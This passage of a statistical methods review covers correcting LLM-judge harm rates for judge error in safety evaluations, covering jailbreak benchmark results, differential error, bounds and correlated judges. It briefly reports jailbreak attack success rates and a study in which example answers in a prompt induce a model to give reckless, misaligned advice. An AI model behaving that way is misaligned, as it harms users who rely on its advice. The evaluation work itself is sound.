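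PPI's advantage depends on the labelled responses being representative of the system. Suppose researchers calibrate judge 1 on 100 harmful and 100 nonharmful responses from elsewhere. The judge flags 90 of the harmful responses and 10 of the nonharmful ones. The total of 100 flags matches the number of harmful responses, so the judge seems not to overcount, and PPI would leave the raw rate at 26%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 20%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Lee and colleagues confirm in simulations that PPI becomes biased when the harm rate differs between the calibration and test sets, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate does not.

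A study that can label a random sample from every system should therefore prefer PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from somewhere else, but it requires the judge to make errors at the same rates there as on the test responses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could change those rates. (The next section covers judges whose error rates differ between the systems in a comparison.)

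### Error rates that cannot fit the MLCommons results

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) shows how badly that requirement can fail. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, in plain form and rewritten with jailbreak techniques. A group of language models served as the judge. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the nonharmful ones as harmful.

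The paper states explicitly that 37.9% is the share of nonharmful responses that the judge flagged. If it were instead the share of flagged responses that are harmless, it would be compatible with any harm rate. Under the paper's definition, the judge's sensitivity is 0.836, its specificity 0.621 and its J 0.457. With those error rates, the judge should flag 37.9% of responses if none are harmful, and more if some are. All the published overall, hazard and attack-category rates are below 37.9%.

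| Published result | Raw rate | Rogan–Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 11.08% | −58.7% |
| All jailbreak attacks | 18.65% | −42.1% |
| Most affected hazard under attack (intellectual property) | 22.66% | −33.3% |
| Most effective attack category (role-play and templates) | 35.7% | −4.8% |

Chance can't explain the large negative values. The judge flagged about 234 of 2,112 responses to plain requests as harmful, but with a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, we would expect at least 800. Maple and colleagues do not say how many of their 859 human-labelled responses were nonharmful, so we can't calculate an exact confidence interval for the 37.9%. But even if only 100 were nonharmful, a simple 95% interval would go no lower than about 28%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the labelled responses came from only 15 original prompts.

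The negative estimates show that the error rates measured on the labelled set do not apply to the whole benchmark, so researchers can't use these published rates to correct the published harm rates. If the judge's sensitivity was still 83.6% on the benchmark, it could have flagged at most 11.1% of the nonharmful responses to plain requests and at most 18.7% of those to jailbreaks. Some of the benchmark's harmful verdicts may still be correct.

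The most likely explanation is that the two sets contain different kinds of nonharmful responses. The labelled set came from jailbreak attacks, 12 models and different prompts, and it may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals and 50% of harmless answers that engage with the request. With those two error rates unchanged, its overall false-alarm rate would be 38% if three quarters of the nonharmful responses engaged with the request, but only 7% if a tenth did.

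Errors in the human labels could also have made the estimated error rates too high. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, but one person labelled the rest. The researchers also used the labelled responses to choose among versions of the judge, but that would normally make the error rates look too low, so it can't explain the overestimate.

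Maple and colleagues warn that the harm rates are not precise estimates. They withhold results for individual models within each hazard because they can't yet give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes. They plan to use a larger set of human labels and a new judge in the next version. To correct the rates in this version, they would need labels for a random sample of its responses, preferably covering each model and both plain and jailbreak prompts.

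Truncation would have hidden the problem by setting all four estimates in the table to zero. Looking only at the difference between plain and jailbreak prompts would also have hidden it. Dividing the published difference of 7.57 points by J gives a plausible "corrected" difference of 16.6 points, although the two corrected harm rates are −58.7% and −42.1%.

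## Comparing two systems when the judge errs differently on each

Researchers who compare two systems often have calibration labels for only one of them. The convenient solution is to estimate the judge's error rates once and use them to correct both harm rates. This changes the size of the difference but not its direction. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the raw rates, and the same sensitivity and specificity apply to both systems, then

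θ₂ − θ₁ = (*p*₂ + Sp − 1)/J − (*p*₁ + Sp − 1)/J = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/J.

When J is above 0, dividing the difference by J keeps its sign and makes it larger unless the judge is perfect. If J is below 0, the division reverses the order of the two systems, but such a judge does worse than chance. Truncating impossible estimates to 0% or 100% can turn a difference into a tie but can't reverse it.

In the invented study of a defence, judge 1's raw rates are 26% without the defence and 32% with it. Correcting for a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 changes them to 20% and 27.5%. The defence still seems to increase harm, by 7.5 points instead of 6. The correction adds no evidence about the direction, because it increases the difference and its margin of error by the same factor.

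Now suppose that judge 1's specificity on the defended system is only 0.80, perhaps because the defence makes the model explain why a request is dangerous, and the judge misclassifies some of these explanations as compliance. The corrected rate for the defended system is then (0.32 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 17.1%, so the defence reduces harm by 2.9 points. The raw increase of 6 points has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 11.6 points if the responses are independent. Researchers who relied on the raw rates would therefore report a statistically significant increase in harm, although the defence reduces it.

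This is differential error, which epidemiologists have studied since the 1950s. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their result to language-model judges: the bias in a comparison depends on the difference in signed error between the two systems, not on the judge's overall accuracy. The signed error is the share of responses that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. For judge 1, it is 8 − 2 = 6 points without the defence and 16.6 − 1.7 = 14.9 points with it. Adding the gap of 8.9 points to the true difference of −2.9 gives the measured difference of +6.

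It follows from the proof that if two judges rank two systems in opposite orders, at least one judge must have different error rates on the two systems. This holds provided that both judges do better than chance, apply the same definition of harm and have graded enough responses to rule out luck. The two judges in the invented study disagree in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a real case in Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's paper on adaptive attacks. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. No single correction applied to both models could reconcile the judges, and without reference labels we can't tell which of them was wrong.

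### Equal accuracy is not enough

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still have different error rates on each, which biases the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true harm rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected observed rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

When half the responses are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), so these figures imply that the two add up to 1.6. The observed rate is (Se + 1 − Sp)/2. The first system's rate of 0.46 therefore gives a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84, and the second system's rate of 0.60 gives 0.90 and 0.70. Out of 100 responses from each system, the judge correctly flags 38 of the first system's 50 harmful responses and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones. For the second system, it correctly flags 45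 and wrongly flags 15.

Youden's J is 0.60 on both systems, so comparing J wouldn't reveal the problem either. The judge is equally good at telling harmful from harmless responses on both, but it is more likely to label the second system's responses harmful. Applying the same correction to both systems would increase the spurious difference from 14 points to 23.3, because the correction divides it by 0.60.

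If two systems have the same true harm rate θ, the expected gap between their raw rates is

θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp,

where ΔSe and ΔSp are the differences in sensitivity and specificity. When a judge is better at both tasks on one system, the two terms partly cancel. When it is simply quicker to say "harmful" on one system, its sensitivity there is higher and its specificity lower, so the terms add up. As with a single harm rate, specificity matters most when harm is rare. At a true rate of 5%, a 10-point difference in specificity creates a gap of 9.5 points, but a 10-point difference in sensitivity creates a gap of only half a point.

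### What changes a judge's error rates

The style of a response can change a judge's error rates even when its content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human labels, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A human annotator who could not see the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewritten responses in each style, and on all of the stories, so the true harm rate was still 50%. But the judges' harm rates changed. The table shows the harm rates and J implied by the published error rates.

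| Judge | Harm rate, original | Harm rate, stories | J, original | J, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 39% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 58% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 55% | 47% | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Under this judge, a model would look 16 points safer just because it tends to answer in stories or because the attack asks for fiction. WildGuard's J hardly changed, but its harm rate fell by 8 points because its threshold for labelling a response harmful rose. Llama Guard 3 shifted slightly in the opposite direction. These are older open models and the sample is small (one response out of 50 is 2 points), so the exact figures matter less than the finding that style alone could change them.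 The other two styles usually had smaller effects.

Judges can also misread behaviour specific to one system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe behaviour that two judges often mistook for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters to a prompt can cause the same problem, because they may make the tested model produce confused text that a judge counts as a successful attack.

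A judge's own knowledge may also affect how it errs on each system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied answer accuracy, not safety, found that judges overrate models that are less accurate than they are, especially models from the same provider or family. When a judge and a model share a misconception, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct.

The evidence that error rates change between attack data sets is weaker. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses to attacks. The first set had 400 responses from four models, including refusals. The second had 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them harmful, and excluded refusals. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each, did best on both sets. Its false-alarm rate was 5.8%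 on the first and 3.9% on the second.

JADES's published percentages are consistent with 11 false alarms among 189 nonharmful responses in the first set and 10 among 257 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The same calculation puts its sensitivity at 91% and 92%. Precision and F1 (which combines precision and sensitivity) are poor tools for detecting differential error because they also depend on how common harm is. The F1 score of another judge, JailbreakBench, falls from 81.2% to 69.6%, but a judge with exactly the same error rates on both sets would show almost the same drop, because harm is rarer in the second set. Mu also attributes the lower scores to the imbalance between harmful and nonharmful responses.

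### Wrong answers with narrow intervals

Fiedler provides the most detailed test of correcting both systems' scores for judge error. The study measures whether models answer exam questions correctly, not whether they are safe. Sensitivity here is therefore the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

Fiedler begins with simulations in which one model is truly 5 points more accurate than the other and the judge has a different J on each. When J differed by 0.05, the 95% intervals from a shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate J, and still less often as J fell. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.3 on one model and up to 0.3 higher on the other. At the largest gap, the shared correction had more bias than the raw rates, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with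 labels from both models performed well throughout.

These simulations probably understate the risk. Fiedler set sensitivity equal to specificity for each model, so the two effects of differential error partly cancelled out. A judge that was more lenient towards one model would distort the comparison more.

The real test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two other models judged their reasoning after Fiedler removed the letter of the final answer. The answer key supplied the correct labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as a researcher might do when adding a new model to an existing evaluation.

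In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the estimates of its lead under each judge, with 95% intervals.

| Biology: Gemma minus Qwen | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw rates | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
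| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) | +0.133 (+0.082 to +0.185) |

The raw rates and the shared correction both favoured the wrong model, with intervals that excluded zero. As expected from the proof, the shared correction mainly divided the raw difference by Qwen's J (0.38 under Mistral Large), which made the wrong result look much stronger.

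Most of the error came from sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The other judge also accepted 75% of Gemma's, so the cause may be the answers rather than the judge. Perhaps Gemma's reasoning was often too brief to grade without the final letter, but Fiedler does not investigate this. The other judge comes from the same family as the model it underrated, so researchers can't reliably predict a judge's bias from its family.

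Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a correction. J for each model shows whether the correction will be stable, and the difference in J between models shows whether they can share a correction. Biology failed both checks. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma, with an interval that included zero, and 0.38 on Qwen.

Using each model's own error rates removes the bias from sharing rates between models, but J was so low here that dividing by it made the separate Rogan–Gladen corrections useless. The interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy ran from 0 to 1.

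PPI++ recovered the right sign because it relies mostly on the labelled answers when J is low. But it estimated Gemma's lead at roughly three times its true size, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler doesn't explain the overshoot. The likely reason is an unlucky split of the questions. Working backwards from the published estimates suggests that Gemma led by about 13 points on the calibration questions, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. This would also explain why the PPI++ estimates were nearly the same for both judges, since they relied on the same labels.

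PPI++ needs labels from both models to do this. With labels from only one, its estimate for the other is unbiased only if λ is 1/J, and Fiedler proves that the formula then becomes the shared Rogan–Gladen correction.

### When the checks look good

In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate (+0.003), and the intervals for the difference in J included zero under both judges. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 0.089 under Mistral Large and 0.057 under Gemma 4 31B, again with intervals excluding zero. So, as Fiedler warns, a statistically insignificant difference in J does not justify sharing a correction.

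Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem for one of the two judges. Mistral Large accepted 89% of Gemma's correct answers and 95% of Qwen's, and the interval for this 6-point difference excluded zero. Fiedler calculates that using Qwen's error rates for Gemma accounts for most of the error in Gemma's corrected accuracy. For the other judge, neither error rate differed significantly between the models, so this check would have missed the problem too.

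A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by about 39 points, but it estimated the difference between them as +0.025, close to the true +0.026. Gemma 4 31B made smaller errors on law but favoured the wrong model. On engineering questions, Gemma 4 31B got the difference right despite underrating both models by about 15 points, while Mistral Large inflated a true lead of 0.012 to 0.093. PPI++ intervals contained the true difference for both subjects and both judges.

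### Labelling responses from each condition

The most direct protection is to have people label a random sample of responses from each condition without knowing which condition each response came from. Their labels provide an estimate of the difference between conditions that doesn't depend on the judge, and a separate confusion matrix for the judge on each condition.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in-context emergent misalignment, in which examples in the prompt, rather than fine-tuning, cause the misbehaviour. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same reckless advice either as earlier answers to imitate or as documents to consult, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses. According to its verdicts, presenting the advice as earlier answers raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 points for financial advice and 31.6 points for advice on extreme sports.

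Two annotators then labelled 320 responses, 80 from each combination of topic and form, and a third settled their six disagreements. The annotators saw only the question and the answer.

| Share misaligned in the labelled sample | Human labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, answers to imitate | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| Finance, documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sports, answers to imitate | 26.3% | 26.3% |
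| Sports, documents | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The human labels reproduce the main result, with gaps of 31.3 and 25.0 points. The published totals imply that the judge made 3 false alarms and 6 misses among the 160 responses to imitated answers, but only 1 miss among the 160 responses to documents. These errors are too few to have created a gap of 25 points or more.

A second check, on later experiments in the same study, cast more doubt on the judge but not on the conclusion. One annotator labelled 80 responses from a sample chosen to include hard cases. The judge had flagged 14 of them as misaligned, all correctly, but had missed 20 others. All 20 came from conditions in which the prompt told the model to continue the bad behaviour or was adversarial in some other way. For example, the annotator found misalignment in all 11 sampled Gemini responses to an instruction to continue, but the judge flagged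 only 2 of them.

These misses made the measured effects too small, since misses can only shrink an effect when harm is almost absent from the control condition. False alarms in the active condition could create an effect that isn't there, but this sample contained none. The misses don't prove that the judge was less sensitive in the active conditions, because the annotator found no misaligned responses in the sampled control conditions that the judge could have missed.

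The gaps in Liu and colleagues' study are unusually large. When the difference is small, labelling by condition may show only that the study can't determine its direction. If the invented study had 200 random labels from each condition, separate Rogan–Gladen corrections would put the defence's effect at −2.9 ± 11.9 points. PPI++ would reduce the margin to 6.3 points, which is still too wide to establish the direction of the effect.

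A sample of 200 labels per condition also can't rule out differential error. With about 160 nonharmful responses in each sample, a test would detect a fall in judge 1's specificity from 0.90 to 0.80 roughly 70% of the time, but a fall to 0.85 only about a quarter of the time. The smaller fall would still lower the defended system's corrected rate from 27.5% to 22.7%. Researchers who have labels from both conditions should therefore use them to estimate each rate separately, instead of testing for a difference and applying the same correction to both conditions if they don't find one.

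### Resampling the pairs

When both systems answer the same prompts, the margin of error for the difference in their harm rates should account for that. Some prompts draw harmful responses from almost any system and others from none, so the two rates tend to rise and fall together from one sample of prompts to another, and part of this variation cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

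Fiedler preserves the pairs with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own data. For the invented study, assuming that both conditions used the same 500 prompts, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, allowing repeats. Each prompt brings along the judge's verdicts on both responses.
2. Resample the calibration responses separately, also keeping any that share a prompt together, and estimate the judge's error rates again.
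3. Correct the two harm rates and calculate the difference.
4. Repeat this thousands of times (Fiedler used 10,000 rounds) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the systems share a calibration set, each resampling round has to use the same error rates for both, because drawing them separately would treat one source of uncertainty as two.

Suppose judge 1 labels both responses harmful for 100 prompts, only the undefended response for 30, and only the defended one for 60. The raw difference is still 6 points, but pairing reduces its margin of error from 5.6 points to about 3.7.

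Other links between responses can widen the interval. Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of harmful examples and used each set with the same 64 questions, so they resampled both the questions and the sets. Their 95% interval for the 30-point effect in finance is 19.8 to 41.1 points. Treating all 1,280 responses as independent would have given an interval of about 26 to 34 points.

Resampling accounts for chance but not for bias. In the invented study, pairing would make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because the interval around the 6-point increase would run from 2.3 to 9.7 points even if the defence truly reduced harm.

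## Bounds and tipping points when the judge's error rates are uncertain

Researchers often have too few reference labels to estimate a judge's error rates precisely on every system, but they can still work out which harm rates are possible under assumptions they are willing to defend. The true rate can fall outside the range they get by counting every dispute as nonharmful and then as harmful, because judges can agree and still be wrong.

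In the invented study of a defence, this range is 20% to 30% for the undefended system. Suppose 40% of the disputed responses are truly harmful. The true rate is then above 30% if more than 30 of the 350 responses that neither judge flagged are harmful, and below 20% if more than 20 of the 100 responses that both judges flagged are harmless.

### What verdicts alone leave open

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without outside information about error rates, judges' verdicts are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%, however many judges are used.

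To prove this, suppose that harmful and nonharmful responses receive the same mix of verdicts, with 20% of each kind flagged by both judges, 10% disputed and 70% flagged by neither. The totals would then match the undefended data whatever the true harm rate was, and nothing in the verdicts rules this out. Assuming that harmful responses get at least as many "harmful" votes as nonharmful ones doesn't rule it out either, because equal numbers satisfy that assumption.

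Without further assumptions, a method that always reports an interval, and whose 95% intervals are valid, must report the whole range from 0% to 100% at least nine times in ten. Grading more responses does not change this.

Few people would believe that a good judge's verdicts are unrelated to harm, usually because someone has compared the judge with reference labels. That comparison is outside information that the proof doesn't use.

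Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions limit it to a range, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not narrow that range to a single value. Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, argue that it is better to report such a range under credible assumptions than an exact figure under doubtful ones.

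### Bounds from a minimum sensitivity and specificity

Suppose researchers can justify lower bounds of A on a judge's sensitivity and B on its specificity. As before, *p* is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful and θ is the true harm rate.

For the upper bound, the judge correctly flags at least Aθ of all responses, and its false alarms can only add to that. So *p* ≥ Aθ, which gives θ ≤ *p*/A. The true rate equals this bound if the judge has a sensitivity of exactly A and raises no false alarms.

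For the lower bound, the judge correctly flags at most θ of all responses and wrongly flags at most (1 − B)(1 − θ). So *p* ≤ θ + (1 − B)(1 − θ), and rearranging gives θ ≥ (*p* + B − 1)/B. The true rate equals this bound if the judge misses nothing and its specificity is exactly B. Together,

(*p* + B − 1)/B ≤ θ ≤ *p*/A,

cut to the range from 0 to 1 where necessary. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that for yes-or-no verdicts, these two assumptions can't give a narrower range.

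With A = 0.85 and B = 0.90, judge 1's verdicts in the invented study give these bounds:

| Invented data, judge 1 | Raw rate | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26% | 17.8% | 30.6% |
| Defended | 32% | 24.4% | 37.6% |

The ranges overlap, so the defence's effect could be anything from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 19.9. If researchers also assume that judge 1's error rates are the same on both systems, the effect must be an increase of 6 to 8 points, because it equals the raw difference of 6 points divided by Youden's J, which is then between 0.75 and 1. Most of the uncertainty about the effect comes from allowing the error rates to differ between systems.

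These bounds do not yet account for sampling error in the raw rates. Using the 95% interval around the undefended system's raw rate of 26% widens its bounds to 13.6% and 35.1%.

Researchers can use judge 2 to check the assumptions without any reference labels. If the same minimum values apply to judge 2, its raw rate of 16% on the defended system means that the true rate is at most 18.8%. But judge 1's results imply a true rate of at least 24.4%. At least one judge must therefore fall below a minimum on the defended system, unless the gap is due to chance, which is unlikely because the gap is about 2.4 standard errors.

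Lowering the minimum specificity of both judges to 0.83 would resolve the conflict between the assumptions, and the defended system's true rate would then have to be between 18.1% and 18.8%. This range is narrow because the assumptions only just fit the data, not because the estimate is precise.

### Where the minimum values come from

Researchers can set A and B from a calibration set, but they should use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate. In the earlier invented set of 200 labels, judge 1 correctly classified 36 of 40 harmful responses and 144 of 160 nonharmful ones. The lower ends of the confidence intervals are about 0.76 for sensitivity and 0.84 for specificity. With these values as A and B, the undefended system's range is about 12% to 34%.

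Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use intervals for the judge's error rates, calculated from a small labelled set, for a different purpose: to keep an estimate of the failure rate from relying on implausible error rates. Narrow intervals make the estimate more stable but bias it if they exclude the true error rates. The researchers chose 75% intervals as a compromise. Bounds need wider intervals, since the lower end of a 75% interval would be above the true error rate about one time in eight.

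Errors in the reference labels can also make the minimum values too high, especially if people and the judge miss the same harms. Suppose annotators miss 10% of harmful responses and never raise false alarms. If the judge catches 90% of the harms they found and none of those they missed, its true sensitivity is 0.81, not 0.90. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives bounds for this situation and applies them to a COVID-19 antigen test. The test missed 15.4% of the cases found by the reference test. If the reference test missed 10% of infections and gave no false positives, the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

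### Bounds on a toxicity rate

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tested their bounds on 1,000 responses, treating expert labels as the truth. The experts labelled 65.0% of the responses toxic, and three older language models each labelled a smaller share toxic.

| Judge | Labelled toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7% to 70.7% |
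| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true rate must lie within all three ranges, so the combined bounds are 49.7% and 70.7%. GPT-4's verdicts alone give the same bounds, so the two weaker judges do not narrow them. When the researchers replaced the measured error rates with lower confidence limits, the bounds widened to 46.8% and 74.4%. They used the same 1,000 responses to measure the error rates and to calculate the bounds, so a fully independent test would be stricter.

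Counting all disputed responses as nontoxic and then as toxic would have given a range of 18.5% to 65.2%. This range barely includes the true rate, and only because two kinds of error happened to cancel out. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, or 9.2% of the whole set, and at least one model wrongly flagged another 9.4% of the set as toxic.

The example also shows why studies should store each judge's verdicts. If the researchers had known only how many judges flagged each response, their bounds would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, because they could not have given more weight to GPT-4. For a larger set of 28,194 responses with only vote counts available, the bounds were 55.4% to 100%.

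### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Dawid and Skene published a well-known method in 1979 for estimating judges' error rates from their verdicts alone. The method starts with a provisional label for each response, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates from those labels. It then uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each response is to be harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

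This works only if the judges err independently given the true label. If one judge misses a harmful response, for example, that must not change the probability that another judge misses it too. Judges then agree more often than chance only because their labels depend on the same true label, so their accuracy can be inferred from their pattern of agreement.

Estimating the harm rate and the judges' error rates from their verdicts alone usually requires at least three judges. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. That is enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are three sensitivities, three specificities and the harm rate. Two judges provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

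Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give equations for three judges that all do better than chance. They use the covariance *c* of each pair of judges' verdicts and a similar quantity *T* for all three. Combining the equations gives

θ(1 − θ) = 1/(4 + *T*²/(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃)).

The sign of *T* shows whether the harm rate is below or above 50%.

The method can go wrong even if judges share only a few errors. In another invented example, three judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the true harm rate is 20%. If their errors are independent, the formula gives exactly 20%. If all three wrongly flag the same 5% of nonharmful responses and their other errors are independent, it gives 23.9%. It also overestimates the judges' specificity as 0.95, because it counts their shared false alarms as agreement about real harm.

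### Evidence that judges err together

Evidence strongly suggests that judges' errors are not independent, including on safety labels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 300 pairs from the safety data set PKU-SafeRLHF. Although the judges came from different companies, the correlation between their errors was 0.60. By a standard formula, three judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, while the judges individually averaged 71%.

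On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the same judges were 91% to 93% accurate but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of these shared errors could come from mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges would all appear wrong on the same mislabelled items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the Dawid–Skene method on language-inference questions. In one data set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The panel's majority vote was 72% accurate, against the 94% predicted for independent judges. Across four data sets, neither Dawid–Skene nor giving accurate judges more weight closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

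In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) report a preregistered study of preference judgments, whose hypotheses and analysis they fixed before collecting the main results. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and the users' votes on them. Three low-cost judges from different companies all gave a definite verdict on 2,351 of these comparisons. All three disagreed with the user's vote on 15.8% of those 2,351, compared with the 3.5% expected if the judges' disagreements with users were independent.

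Han and Kim warn that this does not prove a shared bias. Each comparison has only one human vote, and if that user preferred the worse answer, every competent judge would disagree with the vote. When Han and Kim averaged many votes for each pair of models, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23, which suggests that noisy votes explain much of the result.

Their main finding was that changing the judge can change the ranking. They had predicted that rankings would remain stable even where individual verdicts differed, with a median Kendall correlation above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the human ranking. Across five judges, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a correlation of 0.89 means that 2 pairs are in a different order from the human ranking, 0.67 means 6 pairs, and 0.17 means 15.

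Repeating a comparison with a second judge helped mainly when one judge was poor. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the human conclusion on 22 of 23 pairs of models, and both reached the same wrong conclusion on the remaining pair. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off, was right on only 7 of its 14 statistically significant conclusions. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

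Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests can err together because they measure the same biomarker or because mild cases are hard for all of them. Some statistical models allow for shared errors, but they can give very different estimates of how common a disease is. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, researchers with ten or fewer tests usually can't tell from the data which model is right.

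Ameur and colleagues set a limit on how strongly the judges' errors depend on one another and report every success rate compatible with that limit. In one of their simulations, an AI agent's true success rate was 52.5%. Assuming independent errors gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the actual amount of dependence gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The limit can't be derived from the same three judges' verdicts. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend relying on human labels for a random sample where possible and using the panel of judges only for sensitivity analysis.

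### How wrong the judge would have to be

Researchers can look for the error rates at which the conclusion would change, instead of assuming a range of rates. Unlike the tipping point in *w*, this tipping point also accounts for errors in undisputed verdicts.

In the invented study, suppose that judge 1's sensitivity is 0.90 on both systems and its specificity is 0.90 on the undefended system, but its specificity on the defended system is unknown. The corrected undefended rate is 20%. If the defended rate were also 20%, 100 of the 500 defended responses would be harmful, and the judge would correctly flag 90 of them. It flagged 160 in total, so the other 70 would be false alarms among the 400 harmless responses, a false-alarm rate of 17.5% and a specificity of 0.825. The defence therefore looks helpful only if judge 1's specificity on the defended system is below 0.825.

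The same calculation for each of the other error rates, with the remaining three held at 0.90, gives these results:

| Error rate that changes (invented data) | The defence looks helpful if the value is |
|---|---|
| Specificity, defended | below 0.825 |
| Sensitivity, defended | impossible at any value |
| Specificity, undefended | above 0.983 |
| Sensitivity, undefended | below 0.682 |

The table shows that further human labels would be most useful for nonharmful responses from the defended system. False alarms on these responses could explain the result, but missed harms can't, because even perfect sensitivity on that system would leave a corrected rate of 24.4%. If judge 1 classified 144 of 160 nonharmful responses correctly, the 95% interval for its specificity on the defended system would run from about 0.84 to 0.94 and exclude the tipping point.

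The conclusion can lose statistical significance long before its direction changes. Here, the increase in harm is no longer significant once specificity on the defended system falls below about 0.895, even if all error rates are known exactly.

Changing one error rate at a time can also miss the effect of several rates changing together. The earlier bounds include a 6.1-point reduction in harm even though specificity never falls below 0.90. That reduction occurs when judge 1 misses 15% of harmful responses and wrongly flags no harmless ones on the undefended system, but misses no harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones on the defended system.

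### Drawing error rates from a distribution

Probabilistic bias analysis, a method from epidemiology, also takes into account how likely different error rates are. For a comparison of two systems, researchers would do the following:

1. Choose a probability distribution for the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system.
2. Draw a value for each error rate and use these values to correct both harm rates.
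3. Add random variation to allow for the limited number of responses.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences and how often each system has the lower harm rate.

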